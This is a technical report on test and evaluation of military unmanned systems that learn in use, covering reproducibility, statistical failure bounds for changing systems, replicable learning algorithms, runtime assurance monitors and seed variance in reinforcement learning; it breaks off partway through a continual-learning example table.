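# Reproducible testing of unmanned systems that learn in use, and the withholding of military test data

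## What testing means for an unmanned system that keeps learning

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon that operates on land, at sea, in the air or in space with no person aboard. Armed forces test such systems before buying them to find out how far they will travel, what they will recognise and when they are likely to fail. Most machines stay much the same after the test, apart from wear and repairs. A learning system may not, because experience can change how it responds to the same input. It can then behave differently in the field than it did on the test range, even though nobody has modified it.

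The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for the government engineers who test military robots, gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches. Its decision software is still learning, and afterwards it starts to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be hard to notice from outside. Testers would have to work out whether the new habit is sensible and how it affects missions over other brown ground, such as a dirt track or a ploughed field.

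Suppose a team tested this vehicle a month earlier and timed it over a ten-kilometre route that includes a dirt track. The results for braking distance on tarmac and radio range still hold, because they depend on parts that the learning did not change. The arrival time depends on the choice of route, and the vehicle may now go round the track, burn more fuel and spend longer in view of an enemy. The recorded time is still accurate for the vehicle as it was last month. This report uses the term "evidence currency" for whether such a result also describes the vehicle as it is now.

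Testers therefore need to be exact about what they tested. The test article is the particular system they tested, in the state it was in at the time. For an ordinary truck, a serial number and a list of fitted parts are almost enough to identify it. For a learning system, testers also need a snapshot, a stored copy of everything the system has learned up to one moment. They can trace how the system reached that state using an experience log, the ordered record of the inputs and feedback that changed it. Engineers can also make a frozen version, a copy with all learning switched off. This is much easier to test, but the results are for the frozen version and may stop applying to the vehicle as it keeps learning.

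### Three ways a system changes

Online learning, which the Department of Defense calls dynamic learning, is learning that continues while the system is in use. A typical learned component contains a large set of numbers that turns sensor readings into choices. If a vehicle detects brown ground, drives on and gets stuck, it registers a failure, and an update rule adjusts the numbers so that the same image leads to a different choice next time. This can happen many times in one mission, with no person approving each step. The guidebook also warns that performance can drift away from what the mission needs over time, and that in "catastrophic forgetting" new experience gradually replaces nearly all of the original training. Training for rare situations is the most likely to be lost, since everyday use does not refresh it. For example, a vehicle that spends months on dry roads could lose what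 it learned about ice.

When a system is retrained between missions, its model stays fixed while the vehicle drives. Engineers collect field data, train a new version and install it. Each version can have a number and a date, and there is time to test it before it goes out. That makes retraining far easier to manage, but the result is still not fully predictable. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, cautions that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. A second team with all the training data might therefore still produce a different model.

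A vehicle's behaviour can also change with experience while its software and parameters stay fixed. The vehicle may, for example, mark on a stored map the spot where the branches lay, and a week later the same camera image at that spot leads it to take a detour. It counts as a learning system even though no training has taken place and a tester who compares software versions will find no difference. Wiping the map restores the old behaviour, but no one can promise that the old behaviour of a network can be restored after it has adjusted itself for months without a snapshot.

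Each kind of change poses a more urgent problem if it is already common in the field than if it is confined to prototypes. US military testing is organised around retraining. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers, and treats it as the most mature area for operational testing. The guidebook reports that software-intensive defence programmes are now widely developed through frequent small updates, and considers programmes that update weekly or even daily.

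The guidebook is more guarded about online learning. It presents the capability as a long-term goal and its challenges as "not yet widespread". It gives no count of fielded vehicles that learn this way and names none; the vehicle and the branches in its example are hypothetical. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties, until test procedures for it mature. This omission is weak evidence about what contractors were building in 2025 and 2026, since it reflects the state of test methods rather than of the machines. The manual also requires testers to describe unexpected behaviour that emerges as a system "learns and changes its behavior", so its drafters evidently thought they should provide for such systems.

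Memory has no heading of its own among the guidebook's thirteen specific challenges. It is probably still the most common of the three, because any vehicle that carries a map from one run to the next has some memory. This is an inference from how navigation software works, not a count.

### Repeating a result and reproducing it

A test result is more trustworthy if repeating the test gives the same result. Repeatability means that the same team, repeating the same test under the same conditions, gets the same result within a stated margin. According to the US measurement institute NIST, the procedure, observer, instrument, location and conditions of use must stay the same, with only a short time between measurements. Reproducibility means that a different team, using its own set-up, gets the same result within a stated margin. This standard is harder to meet because the second team has different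 instruments, ground and habits.

The meaning of "reproducibility" varies across fields. In computing, ACM, a large society of computer scientists, labels research that has been checked. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* uses "reproducibility" when an outside group reruns the original authors' materials, and "replicability" when the group builds everything afresh. The second is closer to what this report means by reproducibility. ACM used the two terms the other way round until 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. A contractor who promises "reproducible" results may therefore be promising only that a second team can rerun the contractor's materials, so a buyer should ask whose equipment that team will use.

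The guidebook's example of a faulty vision component shows how a test can be repeatable but not reproducible. The component should recognise stop signs, but it has learned to stop for a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Suppose a team builds a course with twenty stop signs and twenty other objects, none of them red, and counts how often the vehicle responds correctly. On three runs it scores 40, 39 and 40 out of 40. With a margin of two, the result is repeatable. A second team then builds its own course to the same written description, but ten of its twenty other objects happen to be red fuel drums. The vehicle stops for all ten and scores 30. The first team counted correctly, but it could not have found the fault by repeating its course, because none of its other objects were red.

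Independent verification is a check of a test claim by people who answer to neither the developer nor the user. If the second team had worked for the manufacturer, its result would have tested reproducibility but would not have been an independent verification. An outsider can also verify a claim without driving the vehicle, for instance by examining the original recordings and recounting the stops.

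All of these terms depend on the test object staying the same. IUPAC's *repeatability* entry requires "identical test material". The standards body ASTM defines precision through independent test results, which are results not influenced by any earlier result on the same or a similar object. The vehicle in the branches meets neither condition. It gets stuck on its first run, goes around the branches on its second, and may take an even wider detour on its third. Because the vehicle changes between runs, the spread of the three times does not measure chance error, and their average does not describe the vehicle as it was on any run.

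British test engineers Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs described this difficulty some years before the US guidebook, in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 paper from the defence company QinetiQ. They observed that an adaptive system may learn from the tests it undergoes, so every repeat could give a different answer. Such a system has no stable end state to test against. Any trial causes wear, but engineers can see a worn tyre and know roughly how it affects braking. When learning adjusts millions of numbers, the effect may become apparent only when the vehicle next meets brown ground.

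### Who tests a weapon, and what each tester holds

Several groups test a military system in turn, and each ends up with different records. The American arrangement is the best publicly documented, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out much of it.

The developer, usually a private contractor, tests the system first and knows the most about it. Its records include the training data, the trained parameters, the settings of the training process and the results of its trials. Government testers may not get access to these records, so the Department of Defense has its test organisations help shape contracts to secure the right to see datasets and models. In its guidebook, the department tells testers to expect some vendors to call key data proprietary and refuse to share them, even with government evaluators.

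Government developmental testers work while the system is still being designed and is easy to change. They determine whether it meets its technical requirements and under which conditions it fails. They test an AI component by itself, then again inside the complete vehicle, where it has to work with real sensors and vibration. They produce measurements from controlled conditions, simulation results, and the physical data used to check whether the simulation is accurate.

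In operational testing, typical military users operate a system that represents the production model under realistic combat conditions. An operational test agency judges whether a unit equipped with the system could carry out its missions. For systems with AI, the agency also holds back an independent test dataset that shares no items with the training data and that the developers never see. A system trained on the test data could score well without being able to do the task in general. A data authentication group then checks that the recordings are complete, accurate and representative. Data that pass stay separate and unaltered, so a later checker could return to at least one body of evidence.

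An oversight office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sits above the agencies. Operational testing of programmes on its oversight list may not begin until the director has approved the plan, and the office's staff analyse the data themselves. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees. If that report is classified, Congress must also receive an unclassified version, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, a commercial summary of the statute. The office's website, DOT&E, gives the combined value of the programmes it evaluates as more than $3 trillion.

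The office has lost capacity. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense directed it to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A learning system makes this worse because it may need oversight again after every significant change, not just once before production.

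A weapons review is a state's legal check that a new weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to that treaty to conduct one. Legal reviewers seldom run their own trials, so they base their opinion on the engineers' measurements. Any doubt about whether those measurements are still current also applies to the opinion.

None of these groups fits the definition of independent verification given above. The Department of Defense describes its operational test agencies as independent, and they are independent of the contractor and the programme manager. But each agency reports to the chief of the service that will use the weapon. The oversight office is outside the services, but its director answers to the Secretary of Defense. These groups can still judge a system honestly and severely, but there is no check by somebody outside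 the chain of command that wants it.

An outside checker would face two obstacles. The first is that the vehicle being tested changes as it learns. The checker could repeat an ordinary truck's trial with another truck of the same model. Another copy of a learning vehicle would not be a valid substitute, because one that has never encountered the branches may cross brown ground without hesitation. The checker needs the snapshot of the vehicle that was tested, and probably its experience log as well.

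The other obstacle is that the records stay closed. The Department of Defense's definition of scientific rigour includes reporting test details fully enough that "others may reproduce and extend the findings". The same instruction opens the datasets to people with a security clearance and a need to know, who are mostly already inside the defence establishment. This restriction is a bigger problem for a learning vehicle than for a truck, because the learning vehicle's snapshot may contain the developer's most valuable work and its log may show where it has been and what it met there.

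## What theory says about repeating a test on a system that changes

Theorists treat a learning machine as a state that each experience updates. The state, written s, stands for everything the machine has learned so far, including its adjusted numbers and any stored map. When an input x arrives, the machine's behaviour depends on x, on s and on chance, written c. An update rule U then produces the next state:

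next s = U(s, x, c)

Here x includes feedback, such as whether the vehicle got stuck. In a series of tests, the first run starts from state s0 and leaves the vehicle in s1, the second starts from s1, and so on. The result depends on the starting state, the order of the trials, chance, and the surroundings that supply the inputs. In a frozen version, U leaves s unchanged, so every run starts from the same state and the order doesn't matter, as ordinary test statistics assume.

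Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, describe robot tests in nearly the same form. Their state covers measurable properties of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds, and it changes with each action by the tester and each disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The rule that updates the state includes the robot's decision-making. If the robot learns, that rule changes during the test, so the robot's learned parameters must also be part of the state. Weng and colleagues also cite Brethé's criticism that standard repeatability measures treat trials as independent draws from one unchanging distribution of errors, while real robots commonly drift as they repeat a motion.

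The same inputs can lead a learner to behave differently if their order changes. A toy learner, for example, might store one number, a running average that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each input. If the inputs are 0 and then 1, the average stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5. If they are 1 and then 0, it rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. If the learner acts whenever its average is above 0.4, it acts after the first series but not after the second.

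The starting value and sensor noise can also change the result in this example. A copy that started at 1 would finish the second series at 0.5 and act. If a noisy sensor recorded the final 1 of the first series as 0.7, the average would end at 0.35 and the machine would not act. A long warm-up reduces the starting value's weight to only 1/1024 after ten inputs, but the latest input always has a weight of one half. A learner that gave every input equal weight would reach the same average in either order, so the effect of order comes from the update rule, and testers have to check for it in each design.

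Without a snapshot, a tester may be unable to work out a system's starting state by experiment, as the mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland, describes Moore's example of a small machine. For every pair of the machine's states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment can establish which state the machine started in. The input that would answer one question about the starting state also changes the machine's state, which destroys the evidence needed to answer the next. Testers can avoid this problem by trying different experiments on identical copies, which a snapshot can supply for a learning vehicle.

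### What 300 runs without a failure show

Suppose a frozen vehicle completes 300 runs and never fails. If its chance of failing on any one run is p, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A vehicle with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing every run, so the team can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a harmful reaction.

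The calculation assumes that p is the same on every run, that the runs are independent, that they resemble the conditions of use, and that the testers notice every failure. Testers can easily overestimate independence. If the vehicle fails only on wet ground and all 300 runs take place in one dry week, the tests will show no failures, whatever the true failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independent, identical tests can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. They instead include the assessor's doubts about the assumption in the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound.

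If the vehicle learns after every run, the 300 runs test 300 versions, with failure rates p1, p2 and so on up to p300. The chance of a clean record is the product (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p300), and the 5% cut-off now applies to this product. For a given average failure rate, the product is largest when all the rates are equal, so an average above the same 1% would push the product below 5%.

What the vehicle learns on one run affects its failure rate on the next, but a betting argument can account for this. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each run being clean, at fair odds. A clean run multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p), where p is that version's chance of failure, and a failure loses it all. Because every bet is fair, the gambler's expected money stays at £1 whatever the vehicle learns, and the chance of finishing with £20 or more is at most one in twenty. If the versions'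 chances of a clean run multiply to less than 0.05, a clean record would leave the gambler with more than £20, so the probability of such a record is also at most one in twenty. Mathematicians call such a fair game a martingale. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) uses one to prove a guarantee for learning algorithms, and there too the guarantee covers the average of the successive solutions, not any single one.

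The average failure rate may differ greatly from that of the version in the last run. Suppose the first 299 versions were perfect and the last one fails 95% of the time. The product of the success probabilities is 0.05, which is just compatible with the clean record, yet the average failure rate is only 0.3%. This is an extreme case, but one bad experience can change a learner's behaviour sharply, as happened with the vehicle that got stuck in the branches. The vehicle also updates itself after run 300, so the version that leaves the test range has never been tested.

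The evidence becomes useful again if there is a limit on how fast the failure rate can rise. Suppose it can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points per run. The last 244 runs were clean, so by the same reasoning the average rate over those versions is at most about 1.2%. If the rate rose by the maximum at each of the 243 steps between them, the latest version's rate would be about 1.2 points above the average, so it is at most about 2.4%. Using more runs would lower the bound on the average but widen the possible gap between the average and the latest version, and 244 runs gives the smallest total. If the rate can rise by 0.1 points per run, the best window is only 77 runs, and the average and the gap each contribute about 3.8 points to a bound of 7.6%.

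| Largest rise in failure rate per run | Recent runs used | 95% bound on the version in run 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen version) | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 percentage points | 300 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 244 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 77 | 7.6% |
| 1 percentage point | 23 | 23% |
| No limit | 1 | 95% |

More testing does not necessarily help. If the probability of failure can rise by 0.01 percentage points per run, 3,000 clean runs give the same 2.4% bound as 300, because the older runs tested versions of the system that have since had time to change. The bound also keeps rising in service, reaching 12.4% after 1,000 more runs that nobody checks. This calculation puts a number on evidence currency, but it depends on a limit on the rate of change that somebody has to justify.

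### Learning algorithms that give the same answer twice

Some theorists have tried to make the learning itself repeatable. If two teams could train vehicles on separate data and end up with identical machines, tests of one would count for the other. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, gave this idea a formal definition. An algorithm A receives a sample of data and a string of random digits, r, which it uses for its internal choices. It is ρ-reproducible if, for any source of data and two independent samples from it,

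Pr[A(sample 1; r) = A(sample 2; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

The two runs use different samples but the same random digits. Their outputs must be identical, except with a probability of at most ρ. This property was later renamed "replicability" to fit ACM's usage.

Their basic method rounds an estimate to a grid. Suppose two teams each want to measure a vehicle's success rate to within 5 percentage points, with a 1% chance of missing that margin. About 1,060 runs each would be enough. To also report exactly the same figure nine times out of ten, each team must first get within 0.37 points of the truth. The shared random digits then set the position of a grid with cells 9.3 points wide, and each team reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its estimate. If both estimates are accurate, they are at most 0.74 points apart, so the chance that a grid line falls between them is at most 8%. The other 2% of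 the allowed 10% covers the chance that either estimate misses the 0.37-point margin.

This takes about 193,000 runs per team, some 180 times as many as before. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that much of this increase is unavoidable, because the number of samples must grow in proportion to 1/ρ², so halving the chance of a mismatch takes about four times as much data. The extra runs would be wasted on an ordinary test report, since two teams with 1,060 runs each would already be within 10 points of each other at least 98% of the time. Exact agreement is worth the extra runs when a tiny numerical difference can reverse a decision, as it does near the toy learner's 0.4 limit.

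It matters that the grid is placed at random. Weng and colleagues adapt the rounding method to robot testing and let the first team place the grid however it likes, provided the second team uses the same one. That seems too permissive, because if the true value lies on a grid line, two very accurate estimates can still fall on opposite sides of it about half the time.

Strict agreement is impossible for some tasks. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) cites earlier proofs that no replicable algorithm can learn a threshold, the kind of rule the toy learner uses, when the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous scale. The paper instead requires the two learned rules to agree only on most inputs, and gives an efficient method for doing this. However, the inputs on which the rules differ may be the ones that matter to a tester.

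Later work extends the definition to reinforcement learning, where the data depend on what the learner does and the output is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave a method for a learner that has to explore, but the amount of data it needed grew as S⁷A⁷, where S is the number of situations and A is the number of actions. *From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to S²A for tasks with few steps. For 100 situations and four actions, ignoring all other factors, S⁷A⁷ is about 1.6 × 10^18 and S²A is 40,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about 400 on the same scale. The 2025 method is slow to compute, and a faster variant in the same paper would need about four million.

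Exploration was therefore much less of an obstacle than it had seemed. However, the two learners in this result may reach the same final policy through different experiences. A vehicle that learns in use also acts on every intermediate policy, and one of those could cause an accident. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a weak and a strong guarantee, neither of which needs shared random digits. Under the weak guarantee, the final policy almost always comes from a fixed list of limited length, and the strong guarantee extends this to the whole sequence of policies.

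The lists are short by mathematical standards, but a checker could hardly test every entry on a range. With 100 situations, four actions and ten steps, the weak form allows four million policies and the strong form four billion sequences, ignoring constant factors. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the weak list in this example must contain at least 400 policies when the accuracy and reliability requirements are strict enough.

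These results assume that a designer can list every situation, which is unrealistic for a vehicle with a camera. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) instead describes situations by d numerical features. Its guarantee for a learner that explores requires data in proportion to the 56th power of d, which is already a factor of 7 × 10^16 for two features. That is a worst case, and the paper reports identical results from a fraction of an existing dataset in a small simulated balancing task. In its video game experiments, rounding made separately trained neural networks agree more often, though sometimes on the wrong action.

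*Replicable Online Learning* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and Blum, 2024) studies the setting closest to that of a vehicle in service. It requires the entire sequence of actions to match in two runs, even if conditions change over time. Both runs must go through the same schedule of conditions, so the order of trials still matters. The learner changes its behaviour only at the end of each block of time, so small differences in the data rarely make the two runs switch at different times, but it adapts more slowly as a result. The method also assumes that the learner finds out afterwards how well every option would have done, whereas a vehicle normally learns only about the route it took. Eaton and colleagues likewise hold the policy fixed while they collect each batch of data. Both guarantees depend partly on freezing the learner for a while, which test engineers can do directly.

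### Freezing the system

Under the same assumptions, freezing restores the original 1% bound if the testers also stop additions to any stored map. The bound then applies in service until the vehicle learns again or conditions change.

The number of test runs needed grows with the number of updates. If every version had to pass 300 runs, a vehicle with weekly updates would need 15,600 runs a year. Even then, some poor versions would get through. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 runs, so if all 52 versions were that bad, two or three would probably pass. Assessors may be able to carry some evidence over from one version to the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work on cautious statistical methods for a system that replaces an older one in the same setting. Carrying evidence over depends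 on good reasons to believe that the new version resembles the old one.

Testers can also let the vehicle learn during a run and restore the snapshot before the next. Each run then starts from the same state, and 300 runs without a failure bound the chance of failure in the first mission after that snapshot. To cover 20 missions of learning, the team would treat each series of 20 as a single trial and repeat the series 300 times. The bound would still not cover the 21st mission, and the 6,000 missions required are more practical in simulation than on a test range.

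### Limiting the rate of change

The figures for a slowly changing system require a limit, justified before testing starts, on how much its failure rate can change. Restricting how far each update can move the learned numbers is not enough, because small changes in those numbers can cause large changes in behaviour. The toy learner, for example, goes from never acting to always acting when its average moves from 0.39 to 0.41.

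Estimating that limit from the test record is difficult. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, study data whose source changes over time. Using more old data reduces the error due to chance but increases the error due to drift. Earlier methods balanced the two with a known limit on the drift, a requirement that Mazzetto and Upfal call often unrealistic. Their algorithm instead compares the most recent data with a window twice as long, and keeps extending the window until the difference is too large to be chance.

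This is a good way to decide how much old data to use, but it would not certify the vehicle. If no run has failed, the recent runs look the same as the older ones, even if the last version has become dangerous. Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee also includes the unknown drift, so a tester cannot calculate a number from it. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) explains that the drift cannot be estimated from the data when there is only one observation from each stage.

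If engineers saved a snapshot of the vehicle's state after every tenth run, they could test each saved version many times and measure how quickly the failure rate had changed. They would still be assuming that the vehicle will learn no faster in future than it has so far, and that assumption could fail on a new kind of terrain.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a learning component keep changing but restricts what it can do. A fixed, separately tested monitor overrides the component when the component leaves set limits. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a high-performance primary controller, a monitor and a simpler backup controller. In the US ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

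*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a short rule for switching between a primary controller and a backup. The primary controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the system's state one time step ahead. If that state is safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup's command replaces it. A state must count as safe only if the backup could still keep the system within its safety limits from there.

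For example, a ground vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a wall 40 metres away. Its backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop, and the monitor checks a new command every half second. The learning controller outputs a command to hold the same speed. That would leave 32.5 metres, which is enough, so the monitor allows it. The same command half a second later would leave 25 metres, and the monitor allows that too. The next one would leave only 17.5 metres, so the monitor rejects it, the backup brakes, and the vehicle stops 2.5 metres short of the wall.

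This argument does not depend on what the controller has learned. If the vehicle starts in a safe state, every step either leads to another safe state or brings in the backup. The monitor and the backup do not learn, so tests of them can stay current while the learner changes. The monitor and backup would protect against the failures behind the 95% rate in the extreme case above, provided that "failure" means hitting the wall.

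The guarantee depends on the model behind it. If the road is icy and the brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle hits the wall at about 11 metres per second, even though the monitor worked as designed. To allow for ice, the engineers would have to assume weaker braking, which would make the monitor step in much earlier. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, write that, in general, the learner has only as much freedom as the backup's proven safe region allows. They propose using several backups and choosing between them according to the conditions.

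Engineers disagree about how much they must prove in advance. The traditional approach verifies the monitor, the switch and the backup before use. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. Because the backup needs no advance proof, engineers can use a more capable one, but the runtime checks must still be right.

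Even a perfect monitor enforces only the limits engineers gave it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the monitor's purpose as constraining the learner's authority, without making the learner fully verifiable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work focused on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on drivable ground. The vehicle that avoids brown surfaces could satisfy all those limits and still arrive too late. The mission-level framework therefore also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

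Target identification is harder to protect with a monitor. A monitor can check speed, position or distance against a limit because instruments measure them. It can also keep a weapon inside a permitted area or block its release without a human command. But no instrument directly measures whether the object in a camera image is a tank or a tractor. To catch a mistake, the monitor would need its own recognition system, which could also be wrong, particularly if it used the same camera. Withholding fire is a simple backup, but the monitor has to detect when it is needed. If the learning system misidentifies a tractor as a tank inside the permitted area, every measured limit may be satisfied. Evidence that it recognises targets correctly still has to come from trials with known objects, and that evidence applies only to the version tested.

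## Experiments in simulation and the laboratory

A second test of a learning vehicle may give a different result because the vehicle has changed. In the laboratory, results often differ even when the machine has learned nothing between tests. Testers need to know how large this chance variation is before they can tell how much of a difference comes from learning.

### Repeating tests on robots that do not learn

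Weng and colleagues started with ISO 9283, the international standard for testing industrial robot arms. In its positioning test, a robot moves its hand to a target, returns it to a reference point and holds still while instruments measure how far it has missed. Three trials on an industrial arm each gave an average miss of 0.017 mm. The team then tested a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with 250 movements per trial instead of the recommended 20 to 50. The three averages still differed widely, presumably in part because a humanoid has to keep its balance while it reaches. Even 700 movements per trial did not make the results consistent.

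Their fix is for the tester to keep testing until a formula that accounts for the scatter so far shows that the average is accurate enough, then apply the grid rounding described earlier. For the humanoid, the team aimed for an average within 0.1 mm of the true value with 95% confidence, which led to grid cells 0.19 mm wide. Of 200 repeat trials, 196 gave the same figure as the first. Each trial took about 600 movements, at least 12 times as many as the standard recommends. The rounded figure may be off by up to 0.195 mm, more than ten times the industrial arm's average miss.

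These trials are better evidence than the method's guarantee. The proof is supposed to show that two teams will match at least 90% of the time, but its final formula gives only the chance that their estimates lie within one cell's width of each other. Estimates that close can still fall on opposite sides of a grid line. Completing the calculation with the paper's own assumptions gives a little under 60%. The humanoid trials probably did better because their averages were much closer together than the method allows for, and by chance most of them had no grid line between them.

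Simulated tests can disagree in the same way. The Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment (NADE) is a program that estimates how often an automated car would crash. It makes dangerous situations more common than in real traffic and corrects for this in the calculation. Weng and colleagues ran the published code in pairs on an unchanging driving system. Each run continued until its margin of error was 3% of the estimate, yet paired runs gave markedly different risks. With the repair, 95 of 100 pairs matched exactly. Repeatability required extra work on the humanoid, but here the repair reduced it. Even the longest repaired run needed only about an eightieth as many simulated drives as the average original run, because the new stopping rule makes better use of NADE's efficient sampling.

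The team also compared a simulator with a real robot. The robot, a G1, walked under a control program trained by reinforcement learning and kept fixed during the tests. A score from 0 to 1 measured how far it strayed from the commanded motion. All 40 simulated trials gave 0.47, although they used four different ways of choosing the commands. Two trials on the real robot, a week apart, both gave 0.39. One took 240 tests over three days, and the other 222 tests in one day.

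The gap between the simulator and reality may be smaller than it looks, though Weng and colleagues present it as clear. The grid cells were about 0.076 wide, so 0.39 and 0.47 are neighbouring values, and each could be off by 0.078. Before rounding, the averages may have been close together on either side of a grid line. A buyer who wants to know how far to trust a simulator should therefore ask for the unrounded figures too.

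### Training the same system twice

Chance can affect the behavior a machine learns as well as its test score. Reinforcement learning uses random numbers to set a network's starting values and to choose which actions to try. A seed is a number that fixes this random sequence, so researchers can measure the effect of chance by changing the seed and nothing else.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings but different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. A standard test put the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at 0.0016, although the groups differed only by chance. Ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways, so it is not hard to find a split with a large difference. But a reader who saw only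 one of the two averages would not have known that five other runs had given a very different result. Scores also depended on the code. Three published implementations of one algorithm, with the same size of network, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Researchers now use more seeds. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 as standard practice, though it calls reproducibility a significant concern. Even 20 seeds are too few to confirm a small improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with the later stages of training AI models and not with robots, reports that with a typical spread of 5 percentage points between runs, it takes 16 seeds per method to show that one method beats another by 5 points,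 and about 99 to show a 2-point advantage.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the uncertainty shrinks with more random seeds. They trained each method 20 times on each of eight simulated robot tasks, such as walking or reaching past obstacles.

| Training runs per method | Average margin of error, as a share of the score |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |
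| 10 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |

On two of the tasks, the margin was wider after 20 runs than after three, because the first three results happened to be similar and the next 17 differed from them. A test team that stops after three matching trials of a vehicle could make the same mistake and would be unable to detect it from its own figures.

More seeds do not help if two teams unknowingly use different software. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, took five widely used versions of the PPO algorithm, gave them the same settings and trained each five times on 56 video games. Three versions beat a professional human player in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15%. The three better versions also differed significantly from one another in nine games.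 Chance alone would produce about three such differences in 56 comparisons, but several of the nine were far too large to be due to chance. In one game, the original version scored 2.1 million, while the other two of the better three scored about 0.9 million.

The team looked for the cause in the code and found that the original version let each game run for longer. With the same limit, the differences disappeared in three of the nine games but remained unexplained in the other six. The team then repeated part of an earlier study that had recommended settings for another algorithm. With a different version of that algorithm, two of the three conclusions they checked no longer held. A written description of a learning method is therefore not enough for a second team to reproduce a result. That team may also need the exact code, including details that its authors did not think worth mentioning.

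The simulator can also add variation, because many robot simulators pass messages between separate programs with delays that vary from run to run. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) built a drone simulator without these delays. Five training runs with the same seed then produced identical networks, but the final scores of five runs with different seeds still had a spread of about 7%.

Two networks with the same score may also behave differently. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) watched three separately trained versions of a simulated running robot. One began with a small hop, one walked first, and one made a medium-sized hop before a larger jump. Such differences could affect how much noise a military vehicle makes or which side it exposes, even if every version arrives on time.

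Their remedy uses two estimates of an action's value that each learner already keeps. Where these disagree, the learner chooses its actions more randomly, which stops separate runs from settling early on different behaviour. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this made the networks' choices about 100 times more alike on the team's statistical measure, with little loss of performance. The strictest setting lowered the score of the better of two base algorithms by about 5%, and networks for the more complex robots still differed noticeably. The method does not guarantee agreement, as theoretical work on exact agreement does, but it works with the kind of networks that real robots use.

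All these experiments compare networks trained separately from the beginning. They do not measure how different initially identical vehicles become as they learn in use.

### Measuring what a system keeps and loses

Researchers who study continual learning train one system on a series of tasks and measure how learning each new task affects performance on the others. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines that needed common measures for very different systems. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) sets out those measures. Under its method, the system alternates between periods of learning and periods of evaluation, in which a frozen version of it attempts every task.

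Suppose a vehicle learns to drive on gravel and then on mud, and evaluators record how many of 100 runs it completes on each surface:

| Time of evaluation | Gravel | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 20 | 10 |
| After learning on gravel | 90 | 30 |
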